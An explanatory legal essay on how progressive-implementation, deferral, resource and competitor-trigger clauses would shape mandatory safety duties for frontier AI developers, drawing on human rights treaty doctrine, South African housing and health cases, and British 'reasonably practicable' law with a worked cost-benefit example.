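# Progressive implementation and deferral clauses in mandatory AI safety duties

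## What are progressive implementation and deferral clauses?

Progressive implementation clauses and deferral clauses soften a legal duty without abolishing it. A progressive implementation clause lets the duty-holder (the state or company that a law or treaty binds) comply gradually, as its means allow, provided it starts at once. A deferral clause postpones the date on which a duty applies, or gives someone the power to postpone it. Both are familiar from human rights and environmental law. They now matter for AI because legislatures have begun to impose safety duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies are racing one another, which gives them a reason to want more time to comply. The hardest question these clauses raise for AI is whether the law allows, and should allow, a developer to postpone a safety measure because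 a competitor is moving faster.

### One duty, five wordings

A few words can make a large difference to a duty such as this hypothetical one: "a developer shall secure its model weights against theft by states." A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they encode its capabilities. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, pointed out that a thief with the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model without restrictions or monitoring.

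| Wording | What the developer must do tomorrow |
|---|---|
| "shall secure its model weights against theft by states" | It must hold weights that no state can steal, or hold none. |
| "… progressively, to the maximum of its available resources" | It must start work, put what it can afford into protection, and keep moving towards full security. |
| "… so far as is reasonably practicable" | It must have in place every protection that is possible and whose cost is reasonable for the risk it removes. |
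| "From 1 January 2030, a developer shall secure …" | It need do nothing yet. |
| "… unless a competitor deploys without equivalent safeguards" | It must find out what its competitors have deployed, and secure the weights in full if none of them has cut this corner. |

The absolute version is the least workable, though it looks the strictest. RAND sorted defences into five security levels, from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It concluded that nobody could achieve SL5 at the time. Even SL5 would fall short of an absolute duty, because RAND defines it as a system that could plausibly claim to stop most such operations, not all of them. A court that took the wording literally would find every developer with weights worth stealing in breach on the first day. That would amount to a ban on frontier models, which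 a legislature should enact explicitly if it wants one.

The next two versions each contain a resource qualifier, meaning words that limit a duty according to means, cost or technique. "Available resources" comes from a human rights treaty, the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), and "so far as is reasonably practicable" appears throughout Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Under the progressive wording, full security remains the goal, and a developer whose means grow must do more each year. The "reasonably practicable" wording sets no such goal. It requires the developer to do everything reasonably practicable now, and to do more later only if a new protection becomes practicable or the risk rises.

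The version with a date is a deferral clause. The European Union used one to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems. The clause doesn't change what the duty requires. From 1 January 2030 the duty is as absolute as in the first version, so the delay helps only if someone uses the time to make compliance possible.

The last version contains a competitor trigger, a term that loosens or tightens a duty according to what rival developers or states do. Here the relief is unrelated to whether the developer can comply, since a rival's product launch does not make a data centre harder to guard. (A launch may take customers, and so money, which means competition could also affect a clause about resources.) The wording is also logically flawed, because if two developers both deploy without safeguards, each releases the other and neither is in breach. A competitor trigger can also tighten a duty.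 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the developer of the Claude models manages catastrophic risk, includes a promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard where the cost is comparable.

### Why drafters reach for qualifiers

Some of the safeguards do not exist yet. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from the frontier developers, wants those developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on measures such as special buildings and new hardware because developers cannot add them at short notice. For example, the standard calls for AI chips that can block access by the machine that hosts them. Current commercial chips do not meet this requirement, so developers must approach chip makers while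 a chip is still being designed. Other gaps are open research problems. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has poisoned, whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, or whether long-distance links between sites can withstand an attack by a state.

The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. This is one person's guess, since the companies do not publish their level. Writing "SL5" into the law would not solve the problem, because the experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

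Lawmakers can also vary duties by the size of the developer. Under California's *SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that all frontier developers must publish a transparency report before they deploy a new model, but only large ones must publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but it conceded in its findings that their models may one day pose catastrophic risk too. This is the weakness of any relief based on size, because a company's revenue measures what it can afford, not how much harm a thief could do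 with its model.

Standards also lag behind the technology. In March 2026 the SL5 standard was at version 0.1, two years after RAND described the level and about two years before the task force wants developers to be able to meet it. Statutory definitions become outdated too. From 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the thresholds every year, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that only the Legislature can adopt them. Anthropic gives a similar reason for keeping its own policy general, writing that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests or mitigations future models will need.

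These reasons support different kinds of relief. If a safeguard does not yet exist, that is a reason for a later date or a duty that grows over time. A small budget is a reason for a resource qualifier, and a missing standard is a reason to tie the date to the standard's publication. None of these reasons supports a competitor trigger. The argument for that, which Anthropic makes in its policy, is that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

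### The parts of a clause

None of the five wordings is adequate as finished law. How much a clause relaxes a duty depends on what the clause qualifies, what triggers the relief, who decides whether the trigger has occurred, who must prove it, and when the relief ends.

A clause can qualify a duty's content, date or enforcement, and it can apply to only part of the duty. Under section 6 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, for example, anyone who designs or manufactures an article for use at work must carry out any necessary research to discover its risks, and must eliminate or minimise those risks so far as is reasonably practicable. The qualifier applies to eliminating or minimising the risks, but not to the research. A drafter could split the duty to protect model weights in the same way, requiring a developer to complete a study from the first day of how a state might steal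 them, but letting it phase in the protection. Relief is easier to miss when it comes through enforcement. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalty in its chapter on frontier models applies only to large frontier developers.

The trigger may be a shortage of money, the lack of a technique, a date, the absence of a published standard or the conduct of a rival. It matters whether the duty-holder controls the trigger. A developer that has put all its revenue into larger training runs can truthfully report that little is left for security, unless "available resources" includes money it chose to spend elsewhere. No developer can move a date in this way without a change in the law.

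The developer, a regulator, a court or the legislature must then judge whether the trigger has occurred. If the developer decides, the duty constrains it little unless an outsider can review the decision. The burden of proof may matter even more, because so many of the facts are hidden. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether its own competitor scenarios apply. If the invented duty had a competitor trigger, a developer required to prove that a rival lacks equivalent safeguards would seldom succeed, and neither would a regulator required to prove that the rival has them. Whoever carries the burden will usually lose, so assigning it largely determines how much relief the exception gives. SB 53 assigns a burden of this kind in its whistleblower rules. Once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a reprisal, the developer must prove by clear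 and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. A legislature could put a similar burden on a developer that wants more time.

Relief can end on a set date, after a specified event, or never. A carefully drafted clause includes a long-stop date, the latest date on which a postponed duty takes effect, regardless of other events. If a duty is postponed until a technical standard is ready and the committee never finishes it, the duty still takes effect on the long-stop date. The invented competitor clause has no long-stop date, so one careless rival anywhere could keep the relief in place permanently.

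### Whom each instrument binds

The same words have different force in a statute, an official code, a company's own policy and a treaty.

A statute directly binds the people and companies it describes. The 1974 Act places its main duty on every employer, and an employer cannot amend the qualifier if it proves inconvenient. An official code is subordinate to a statute and explains how to satisfy it. For example, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) explains that the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives concrete form to provisions of the EU's AI Act. Companies choose whether to sign the code, but the Act still binds those that decline, and they must show compliance by other means.

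A safety framework is a developer's published document setting out which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and by March 2026 11 other companies had adopted similar ones, by Williams and Freund's count. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, and its board approves any change after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company also keeps a list of dated safety goals. One entry in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that the company sets its own deadlines. Anthropic had given itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that was at least as good as the outside participants in its bug bounty. It finished in October 2026. Anthropic chose the date, judged the result and took the goal off the list. It could also have moved the date, and the page has a place for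 goals that the company has "meaningfully modified".

A measure can move from one kind of instrument to another, such as from a voluntary commitment to a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that legislation require embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, has already voluntarily committed to using them. Until such a law exists, Anthropic can withdraw its commitment, and its competitors do not have to make one.

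SB 53 combines the two forms. Under this publish-and-comply law, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow its own safety framework, and can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A qualifier that a company writes into its framework can therefore limit its legal duty. Anthropic, however, keeps a separate compliance framework for its statutory obligations, so California does not automatically enforce the terms of its voluntary policy.

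A treaty would normally reach developers only through their governments. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a party as a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force, so developers are not parties. In a treaty, the invented duty would have to read something like "each State Party shall ensure that developers in its territory secure their model weights", and a developer would normally owe nothing until its government passed a law. The qualifier "to the maximum of its available resources" would then refer to the state's money, inspectors and expertise rather than the developer's, so a very rich company could operate under a government that lawfully did little. That government could still impose an absolute duty at home. If it passed no law at all, it might well breach the treaty, and under the Vienna Convention it could not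 use its domestic law as an excuse, but the developer would not be in breach.

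## How have courts and treaty bodies read "progressively" and "available resources"?

The words "progressively" and "available resources" appear in the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, which the United Nations adopted on 16 December 1966 and which came into force on 3 January 1976. The Covenant covers rights such as housing, food, health care and education, which few countries can provide for everyone at once. Governments that fall short tend to say they lack the money. A UN committee has had to decide when to accept that explanation under the Covenant, as has the Constitutional Court of South Africa under a constitution with similar wording.

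### Article 2(1), phrase by phrase

The qualifiers all appear in one sentence of the Covenant, Article 2(1). The standard interpretation of that sentence is *General comment No. 3* (1990), by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The committee's 18 independent experts monitor how states carry out the Covenant.

| Words of Article 2(1) | The committee's reading |
|---|---|
| "undertakes to take steps" | The state must start within a reasonably short time after the Covenant binds it, and its steps must be "deliberate, concrete and targeted". |
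| "individually and through international assistance and cooperation" | States in need should draw on help from abroad, and states that can help have an obligation to do so. |
| "to the maximum of its available resources" | Resources include what other countries make available as well as what the state already has. |
| "with a view to achieving progressively the full realization" | The state may take time, but it must move "as expeditiously and effectively as possible" towards the full right. |
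| "by all appropriate means" | The state chooses the means and should explain its choice. Passing laws may not be enough, and the committee has the last word on whether the means were appropriate. |

The undertaking "to take steps" has no qualifier. The committee points out that the French text reads "to act" and the Spanish "to adopt measures". Only the result may come gradually, so a government that cannot afford to house everyone must still count the people who are homeless, plan how to house them, and not discriminate in whatever it does provide. Britain's 1974 Act similarly separates researching a risk from reducing it.

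The sister treaty, the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), makes no such allowance. Its Article 2 requires states to respect and ensure the rights immediately, so a government cannot phase out torture as its budget permits. Cost does not fully explain why the drafters chose to make these duties immediate and the economic and social ones progressive, since fair trials and elections also cost money.

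### The minimum core and the rule against going backwards

If progress were the only requirement, a state could comply by improving a desperate situation very slowly. The committee therefore read into the Covenant a minimum core of each right, which a state owes at once unless it can offer the strictest justification. In the committee's view, a state is prima facie in breach if any significant number of its people lack essential food, essential primary health care, basic shelter or the most basic education. It argued that without this core, the Covenant would lose most of its reason to exist.

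A state that fails to meet the minimum core may still cite a lack of resources, but it must demonstrate that it made "every effort" to use all its available resources to meet these obligations first. The committee did not specify how much food or what kind of shelter the core includes. The phrase "minimum core" does not appear in Article 2(1), and the committee inferred the concept from more than a decade of reading states' reports.

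The committee also adopted a rule of non-regression, under which a state may not lower the level of protection it has already reached without strong justification. The state must consider any deliberate backward step with the greatest care and justify it in light of all the Covenant's rights and the full use of its maximum available resources. It may close a clinic, for example, but the need to save money is not a sufficient justification.

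When governments began to negotiate a procedure for individual complaints, they wanted to know how the committee would apply all this to a particular case. It replied in *An Evaluation of the Obligation to Take Steps* (2007). A shortage of resources, the committee wrote, can never justify inaction by itself. In judging whether a state's steps were reasonable, it may consider how long they took, whether they were arbitrary or discriminatory, whether the state chose the option that restricted rights least, and whether it gave priority to grave situations and to disadvantaged people. A state that has taken no steps, or has gone backwards, bears the burden of proof. If it blames a lack of resources for a backward step, the committee will look at criteria such as:

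- the country's level of development;
- how severe the alleged breach is, and in particular whether it affects the minimum core;
- the current state of the economy, especially whether there is a recession;
- other serious claims on the state's resources, such as a recent natural disaster or armed conflict;
- whether the state looked for low-cost options;
- whether it sought help from abroad, or turned help down without sufficient reason.

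None of these criteria concerns what other states do. The list is open-ended, and foreign competition could contribute to a recession, but a neighbour's lower spending on health care does not by itself count in a government's favour with the committee.

The committee also promised to respect each state's "margin of appreciation", its freedom to choose the measures that suit its circumstances. A United Nations record of the negotiations shows that Canada and the United States doubted that any outside body could judge these duties without taking over national budgets, while South Africa maintained that all these rights could be adjudicated. South African judges had been deciding such cases since 1997.

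### Four South African cases

Sections 26 and 27 of South Africa's 1996 constitution give everyone a right of access to housing, health care, food, water and social security. The state must take "reasonable legislative and other measures, within its available resources", to realise these rights progressively. This wording favours the government more than Article 2(1) does, because it includes the word "reasonable" and leaves out "maximum".

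Thiagraj Soobramoney, an unemployed man of 41 with irreversible kidney failure, needed dialysis two or three times a week to stay alive. Addington Hospital in Durban had 20 dialysis machines, some in poor condition, and was treating 85 patients when it should have had about 60. It accepted chronic patients only if they were eligible for a transplant, and Soobramoney's heart disease ruled him out. *Soobramoney v Minister of Health (KwaZulu-Natal)* (Chaskalson, 1997) held that his dialysis was not "emergency medical treatment", which the constitution says no one may be refused, so his claim depended on available resources. Dialysis twice a week cost the state about R60,000 per patient per year, and admitting everyone in the same condition would have made the programme collapse. The court dismissed his appeal.

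Soobramoney's lawyers argued that the state could give the clinic more money. Chaskalson replied that the provincial health department had overspent by R152 million the year before and was heading for an overspend of R700 million, and that courts should be slow to interfere with rational decisions made in good faith by politicians and doctors. The court did not consider whether the health budget should have been larger, so "available" meant, in effect, whatever the government had already decided to spend. Scott and Alston, in *Adjudicating Constitutional Priorities in a Transnational Context*, warned that the judgment would be problematic if the court repeated its approach in later cases.

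The government lost the next case. Irene Grootboom was one of 390 adults and 510 children who had put up shacks on private land earmarked for low-cost housing. Most had come from a partly waterlogged squatter settlement near Cape Town, and some had been on the waiting list for a subsidised house for seven years. In May 1999, at the start of winter, the municipality paid for their eviction. The evictors came a day early and bulldozed and burned the shacks.

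In *Government of the Republic of South Africa v Grootboom*, Yacoob (2000) held for a unanimous court that the state's housing programme fell short of the constitution because it contained nothing for people with no roof over their heads. The state had made real progress, with some 362,000 houses built or under construction between March 1994 and September 1997. But the Western Cape was building about 22,000 houses a year while demand grew by 20,000. At that rate, the shortage of 206,000 homes in metropolitan Cape Town alone would have taken about a century to clear. Yacoob accepted that a programme might leave out emergency relief if it could house most people fairly soon, but this one could not.

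The court declared that the state had to plan, fund and carry out relief for people in desperate need. It left the amount of funding to the government, and the country's Human Rights Commission agreed to monitor the result. Grootboom did not gain a right to a house or even a tent on demand. At the hearing, the authorities had offered the group a site with basic services and materials for temporary shelter. They did not honor the offer, and about four months later the group had to return to court to get rudimentary services.

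*Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign* (2002) concerned nevirapine, a drug that reduces the risk of a mother passing HIV to her child. According to Gintis, in *Minister of Health v. Treatment Action Campaign*, the manufacturer had agreed to supply it free for five years, but the government restricted it to pilot sites while studying its benefits. The High Court found it unreasonable to withhold the drug from other public clinics where doctors thought it necessary, and to have no timeframe for a national programme. The government appealed and lost. The main finding, according to the Dullah Omar Institute's *Minister of Health and others v Treatment Action Campaign and others*, was that continuing research did not justify delaying a comprehensive programme.

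ESCR-Net's *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign (TAC)* reports that this time the court gave specific orders: the government had to make nevirapine available in hospitals and clinics, provide counsellors, and take reasonable measures to extend testing throughout the public health sector. This was an easier case than Soobramoney's because the government could get the drug free. It still had to pay for counselling and testing, but it could hardly argue that it could not afford the drug.

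In *Mazibuko v City of Johannesburg* (2009), residents of Phiri, a poor part of Soweto, challenged the city's allowance of 6,000 litres of free water per household per month. They also objected to prepaid meters, which cut off the supply when a household had used its allowance and bought no more. The High Court ordered the city to provide 50 litres per person per day, and the Supreme Court of Appeal reduced this to 42. The Constitutional Court refused to set any quantity and found both the allowance and the meters lawful. It counted in the city's favour that the city had kept revising its policy, even during the litigation.

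### Reasonableness or a minimum core?

In all four cases the court asked whether the government had acted reasonably, and it never set a minimum core. In *Grootboom* lawyers for two outside organisations had urged it to follow the UN committee, and Yacoob did adopt the committee's reading of "progressive", including the rule on backward steps. He did not adopt the minimum core, mainly because the court lacked information. The committee had developed the idea from years of states' reports, and the court had nothing comparable. People's needs also differed, since some needed land, some needed land and a house, and others needed only finance. Yacoob did not rule out using a minimum core as evidence of what is reasonable, if a later court had enough facts to define one.

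The Community Law Centre and the Institute for Democracy in South Africa tried again in the nevirapine case, arguing that the right to health care had a minimum core and that nevirapine was part of it. The court ordered the government to supply the drug but rejected the proposed distinction between a minimum core and the state's qualified duty.

The case for the court's approach is partly democratic. A judge who sets a figure for water or dialysis is moving public money away from people who are not in the courtroom, and voters cannot remove the judge for choosing badly. A reasonableness test leaves those choices with elected politicians but still lets judges reject a bad plan. Under Yacoob's version of the test, a plan must cover urgent and long-term needs, give each level of government clear tasks, have enough money and staff, and work in practice. The court will not ask whether the government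 could have spent the money better.

Supporters of a minimum core reply that nobody can judge whether a measure is reasonable without first saying what it has to achieve. Their objection is strongest against *Mazibuko*, where the dispute was about an amount and the court declined to name one. It is weaker against *Grootboom*, where the court required the programme to provide for people in desperate need. That protected much the same group as a minimum core would have, although as part of a plan and not as something each person could claim. The reasonableness test works well when a government has left out a whole group of people, but it works poorly when the question is how much is enough. Many AI safety duties are about degree, so a court that asked only whether a developer had a reasonable security programme might never have to decide whether the programme could stop an attack by a state.

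### Madrid's houses and an eviction in Italy

Under the Optional Protocol, which sets up a complaints procedure, the UN committee has read "available resources" more strictly than the court did in *Soobramoney*. *Views adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol* (2017) concerns Mohamed Ben Djazia and Naouel Bellili, who rented a room in Madrid with their two small children. Ben Djazia had been applying for public housing since 1999. After the lease ran out and the family could no longer pay, a court ordered their eviction, and they spent ten days in a shelter and then four nights in their car. The committee accepted that the landlord had good reason to evict them, but held that Spain still had to provide alternative housing or show that it could not.

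Spain argued that Madrid's housing institute received about 8,000 applications a year and had about 260 homes to allocate. The committee replied that in 2013 the same institute had sold 2,935 houses and other properties to a private company for €201 million to balance its budget. Because Spain did not explain why the sale was necessary when so many people were waiting, the committee found a violation. It added that budget changes in a severe crisis must be temporary, necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory. Warwick (2018), in *Djazia and Bellili v Spain*, called it the committee's strongest finding on non-regression up to that point.

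Chaskalson took the health budget as given, whereas the committee asked what had caused the shortage. For a duty-holder that controls its own spending, this is probably the most important difference in the doctrine. On the committee's reading, a duty-holder that chose to give up resources must justify that choice.

The committee applied the same test in February 2026, in its *Views adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol* (2026) on a complaint against Italy. A family of four with an income of about €10,000 a year lived in a subsidised housing complex near Rome whose builder had gone bankrupt. The stated reason for the eviction order was that an empty house sells better at auction. When a state has made every effort and still cannot offer permanent housing, the committee allows temporary accommodation as a step towards it, but this family received neither. Italy did not explain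 why it had been unable to help when it first learned of their situation, or justify its rule that automatically barred from the housing list anyone occupying a home without legal title.

The committee found a violation without estimating what Italy could afford. Spain had also lost because it did not explain itself, and neither case settles how much a state must spend if it gives a full account. Enforcement is also weak. The committee had asked Italy to suspend the eviction while it considered the complaint, but the authorities evicted the family in September 2024, which the committee held was a separate breach. In both cases it called on the state to reassess the family's housing needs, pay compensation and legal costs, and change national law and practice. According to the Italian complainant, officials maintained that the committee's decisions do not bind the state.

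### From states to companies

Judges allow a state time, and hesitate to rearrange its priorities, because it owes many duties at once and must pay for them from one public budget. Money spent on Soobramoney's dialysis would have been unavailable for other patients, and a government cannot choose to have no sick or homeless citizens. A frontier developer, by contrast, chooses to create the risk of theft or misuse when it trains a model, and if it cannot afford the safeguards it can decide not to train the model. The other claims on its budget are largely commercial. The democratic argument for deference does not apply, because no electorate chose the company's priorities.

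The committee's 2007 statement supports a similar conclusion by distinguishing between respecting a right (not interfering with it), protecting it from third parties, and fulfilling it (providing something). Respecting a right need not require significant resources, but protecting or fulfilling it often does. Yacoob likewise held that the duty not to impair access to housing falls on the state and on "all other entities and persons". A developer's duty not to endanger the public is mainly a duty of non-interference, the kind least suited to gradual compliance.

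Guarding a model is expensive and takes much more than restraint, and a developer might object on those grounds. Company safety law does let companies consider cost, usually through the words "reasonably practicable". But a company that finds the cost too high can avoid creating the risk, an option that a state does not have. The objection is more persuasive if stopping would itself do harm, for example by withholding a valuable medical tool or leaving the field to less careful companies.

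Progressive wording suits the government that supervises a developer much better than it suits the developer. In the Spanish case, the committee held that a state can be responsible for harm done by a private party if it failed to take appropriate measures to prevent it. Those measures cost public money, and a poor country may need years to train inspectors who understand AI. A treaty could therefore let states build up their inspectorates progressively while requiring them to impose immediate duties on developers.

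Several parts of the doctrine would work for companies with little change. A developer that needs more time for a safeguard can be required to begin at once, measure how far it falls short, and publish a plan with dates. It can also bear the burden of proving that it lacks the means, since it keeps the accounts. A regulator could ask why it paid for a larger training run when it had not yet paid for security, which parallels the question Spain failed to answer. The nevirapine case suggests that a developer should also not hold back a cheap and available safeguard while it studies a better one. Non-regression also transfers, and would require a developer to justify weakening an existing safeguard.

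The minimum core is harder to transfer to AI safety duties. Yacoob explained that the committee generally sets it by the needs of the most vulnerable people whom a right protects. That measure is unhelpful when an accident could affect everyone. A minimum core for AI developers would have to consist of specific safeguards. Legislatures are better placed than the South African judges to define them, because they can commission the technical evidence beforehand.

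A developer under competitive pressure could still try to invoke the resource qualifier by arguing that a rival has taken its customers, its revenue has fallen, and it can no longer afford the safeguard. Under the doctrine, this would count as a claim about money, and the rival's conduct would carry no weight in itself. The developer would have to disclose its accounts and show that it had cut its other spending first, which would be very hard if it were still expanding its training runs.

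## What do "feasible" and "reasonably practicable" demand of a company?

The Covenant lets a poor state do less than a rich one, at least for a time. Workplace safety law in Britain and the United States lets cost limit what companies must do, but it rarely lets a poor company do less than a rich one, so a company can be required to provide its workers with a safeguard it cannot afford. A British court compares the cost of a safeguard with the risk it would remove. An American regulator considers how much protection a whole industry can provide without ruining itself.

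### The British test: cost against risk

Section 2(1) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of all its employees, so far as is reasonably practicable. Failing to do so is a crime. Under section 40, the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did, so a company must be able to justify not doing more.

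In 1975 an MP asked the government to move this burden to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying in UK Parliament's *Health and safety breaches proof* that defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their statutory duty. On this view, section 40 requires a company only to show work it should have done before the accident.

Judges still interpret the phrase through cases older than the Act, as the textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable* notes. The most important is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a widow's claim from the 1940s. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road (an underground passage). According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a summary by a British advice charity, an owner could escape liability only by proving that it was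 not reasonably practicable to avoid or prevent the breach.

Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner is excused only if the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. A safeguard is therefore still compulsory when the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

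### A worked example

The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator known as HSE, tells its inspectors that the disproportion "must always be gross" but has no formula for how large it must be. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* does show how to do the arithmetic. Suppose that an accident has an annual probability *p*, that it would do harm worth *H*, and that the plant will run for another *T* years. A safeguard that removes the risk completely has a benefit of

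*B* = *p* × *T* × *H*.

A company may refuse a safeguard only when the safeguard's cost divided by its benefit is greater than the disproportion factor, a number above 1 that rises with the risk.

HSE applies this to a chemical plant with 25 years left to run and a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion each year. The money values date from 2003.

| Harm from one explosion | People | Value per person | Total |
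|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £26,736,000 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £8,288,000 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £2,050,000 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £60,000 |
| All harm (*H*) | | | £37,134,000 |

The chance of an explosion over 25 years is about 0.00025, so eliminating it is worth about £9,283. HSE considers a disproportion factor above 10 unlikely for such a plant, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

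Now suppose a supplier offers a system that would eliminate the risk for £60,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, because it costs more than six times the benefit. Under the British test, with a factor of 10, the company must buy it. The company might not be able to justify refusing even a £200,000 system, which costs more than 21 times the benefit and about twice the limit. HSE warns that the inputs to such a calculation can be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and that a company has no compelling case for refusing a system whose cost exceeds the limit by less than that, unless it has already used the extreme values. If the true chance of an explosion were 3 in 100,000, the limit would rise to about £279,000 and the company would have to buy the £200,000 system too.

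The result depends heavily on the probability. At 1 in 1,000 a year, the same explosion would justify spending £9.3 million. Engineers can often estimate how often a valve or a tank fails, but nobody has a comparable record for the theft of a frontier model by a state. HSE notes that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely accidents with severe consequences.

Inspectors usually avoid this calculation. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* ("as low as reasonably practicable") says they decide the great majority of cases by established good practice, and use formal analysis for high hazards and for complex or novel situations. Frontier AI would be among the cases needing formal analysis, where the calculation matters most and the estimates are least reliable. Because section 40 puts the burden of proof on the defendant, that uncertainty would count against the developer.

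### What a company may count as a cost

HSE lets a company count the cost of installing, running and maintaining a safeguard, of training staff to use it, and of any production lost because the plant runs more slowly. The company must subtract whatever the safeguard saves. It may count losses from a shutdown only if the sole purpose of the shutdown is to install the safeguard. A measure that would not justify a special shutdown may still be reasonably practicable during the next planned maintenance, if that is soon. The company may therefore delay the measure briefly for a practical reason, but only until that maintenance.

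The checklist also distinguishes lost production from deferred production. Oil left in the ground while engineers work on a platform can be extracted later, so the company may count only the interest on the delayed income and some extra operating costs. A developer that holds back a model for three months to finish a safeguard could be in the same position, with most of its income only delayed. But if customers moved permanently to a rival in the meantime, the developer could argue that it had lost the income from them.

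HSE's checklist mentions market share only as something a company may lose after a major accident. A court might still count sales lost to rivals as one of the costs, but the developer would have to prove that the total cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. A rival could also reduce the benefit of preventing a theft. If it had already released a model with the same dangerous capabilities, the theft of a second one might add less harm. In both cases the rival's conduct matters only if it changes a cost or a risk that the developer has to prove.

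Under the British test, HSE can reject a company's design for a new installation if it leaves too much risk. But if the company could not achieve "the very essence or ethos of the business" in any other way, HSE accepts that it cannot use the test to stop the project. HSE then considers how to reduce the risks of that design. It expects such cases to be rare, but a frontier developer would surely argue that training frontier models is the essence of its business. If that argument succeeded, "reasonably practicable" would govern how the developer trained a dangerous model but would not require it to refrain. The checklist does set an outer limit, because a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk. A legislature that wants a regulator to be able to stop a training run should still provide that power separately.

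### The challenge under European law

The European Commission thought Britain's "reasonably practicable" qualifier was too generous. A 1989 European directive makes employers responsible for keeping their workers safe and healthy in everything connected with the job, and its preamble states that safety should not be subordinate to purely economic considerations. The directive lets member states relieve employers of responsibility for unforeseeable or exceptional events beyond their control, but it contains no general exception for cost. The Commission complained to Britain in 1997 and sued in 2005.

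Britain replied that its defence was narrow because an employer had to show gross disproportion, which the courts assessed objectively, without considering the employer's financial position. The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007). It held that the directive imposes a general duty of safety but does not require states to make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault. The Commission had not proved that "so far as is reasonably practicable" fell short of that duty.

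The court did not accept that the directive's drafting history showed an intention to impose liability without fault, though that history had seemed to favour the Commission. Britain and Ireland had asked for the same qualifier in the directive itself, and a working party had refused.

The ruling left the qualifier in place but did little to endorse it. Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, complained of the judgment's "Delphic obscurity". McDonald (2007), in *Being reasonable*, pointed out that the Commission lost because its argument was not clear enough or well enough supported by evidence, and suggested that the matter might not be over. The case is therefore weak authority for saying that European law approves of weighing safety against money. It is more useful for showing that Britain, to defend its law, had to argue that a company's lack of money is no excuse.

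### Common practice and better knowledge

HSE tells inspectors not to assume that following industry practice is enough, since even a universal practice may not be good practice, and new technology can make a higher standard reasonably practicable. Once a better safeguard has become relevant good practice, a company cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to avoid it unless its alternative is at least as effective. A company's duty can therefore become stricter as its competitors improve their safeguards. If several developers showed that a new way of protecting weights worked, and it became accepted good practice, the remaining developers would struggle to argue that it was impracticable.

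Official guidance gives a company more protection than custom does. The UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) concerned knitting workers in Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire who had lost some hearing before 1990 after exposure to noise between 85 and 90 decibels. A 1972 government code of practice had set the limit at 90. The workers argued that their employers had been negligent and had broken the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to keep workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable.

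The Court of Appeal had largely agreed with the workers. It made employers with average knowledge liable from January 1988, and those with more than average knowledge from late 1983, according to the press summary published by The National Archives (2011). It also gave employers only six to nine months to introduce protection once they should have known of the danger, instead of the two years the trial judge had allowed, as UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* explains.

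The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision by three votes to two. Jacklin (2020), in *Baker v Quantum [2011] UKSC 17*, reports that the majority took account of the risks that people regarded as acceptable at the time and upheld the two-year period. The judges had thus created a short deferral period that ran from the date of knowledge, and a company could not extend it by pointing to slower rivals.

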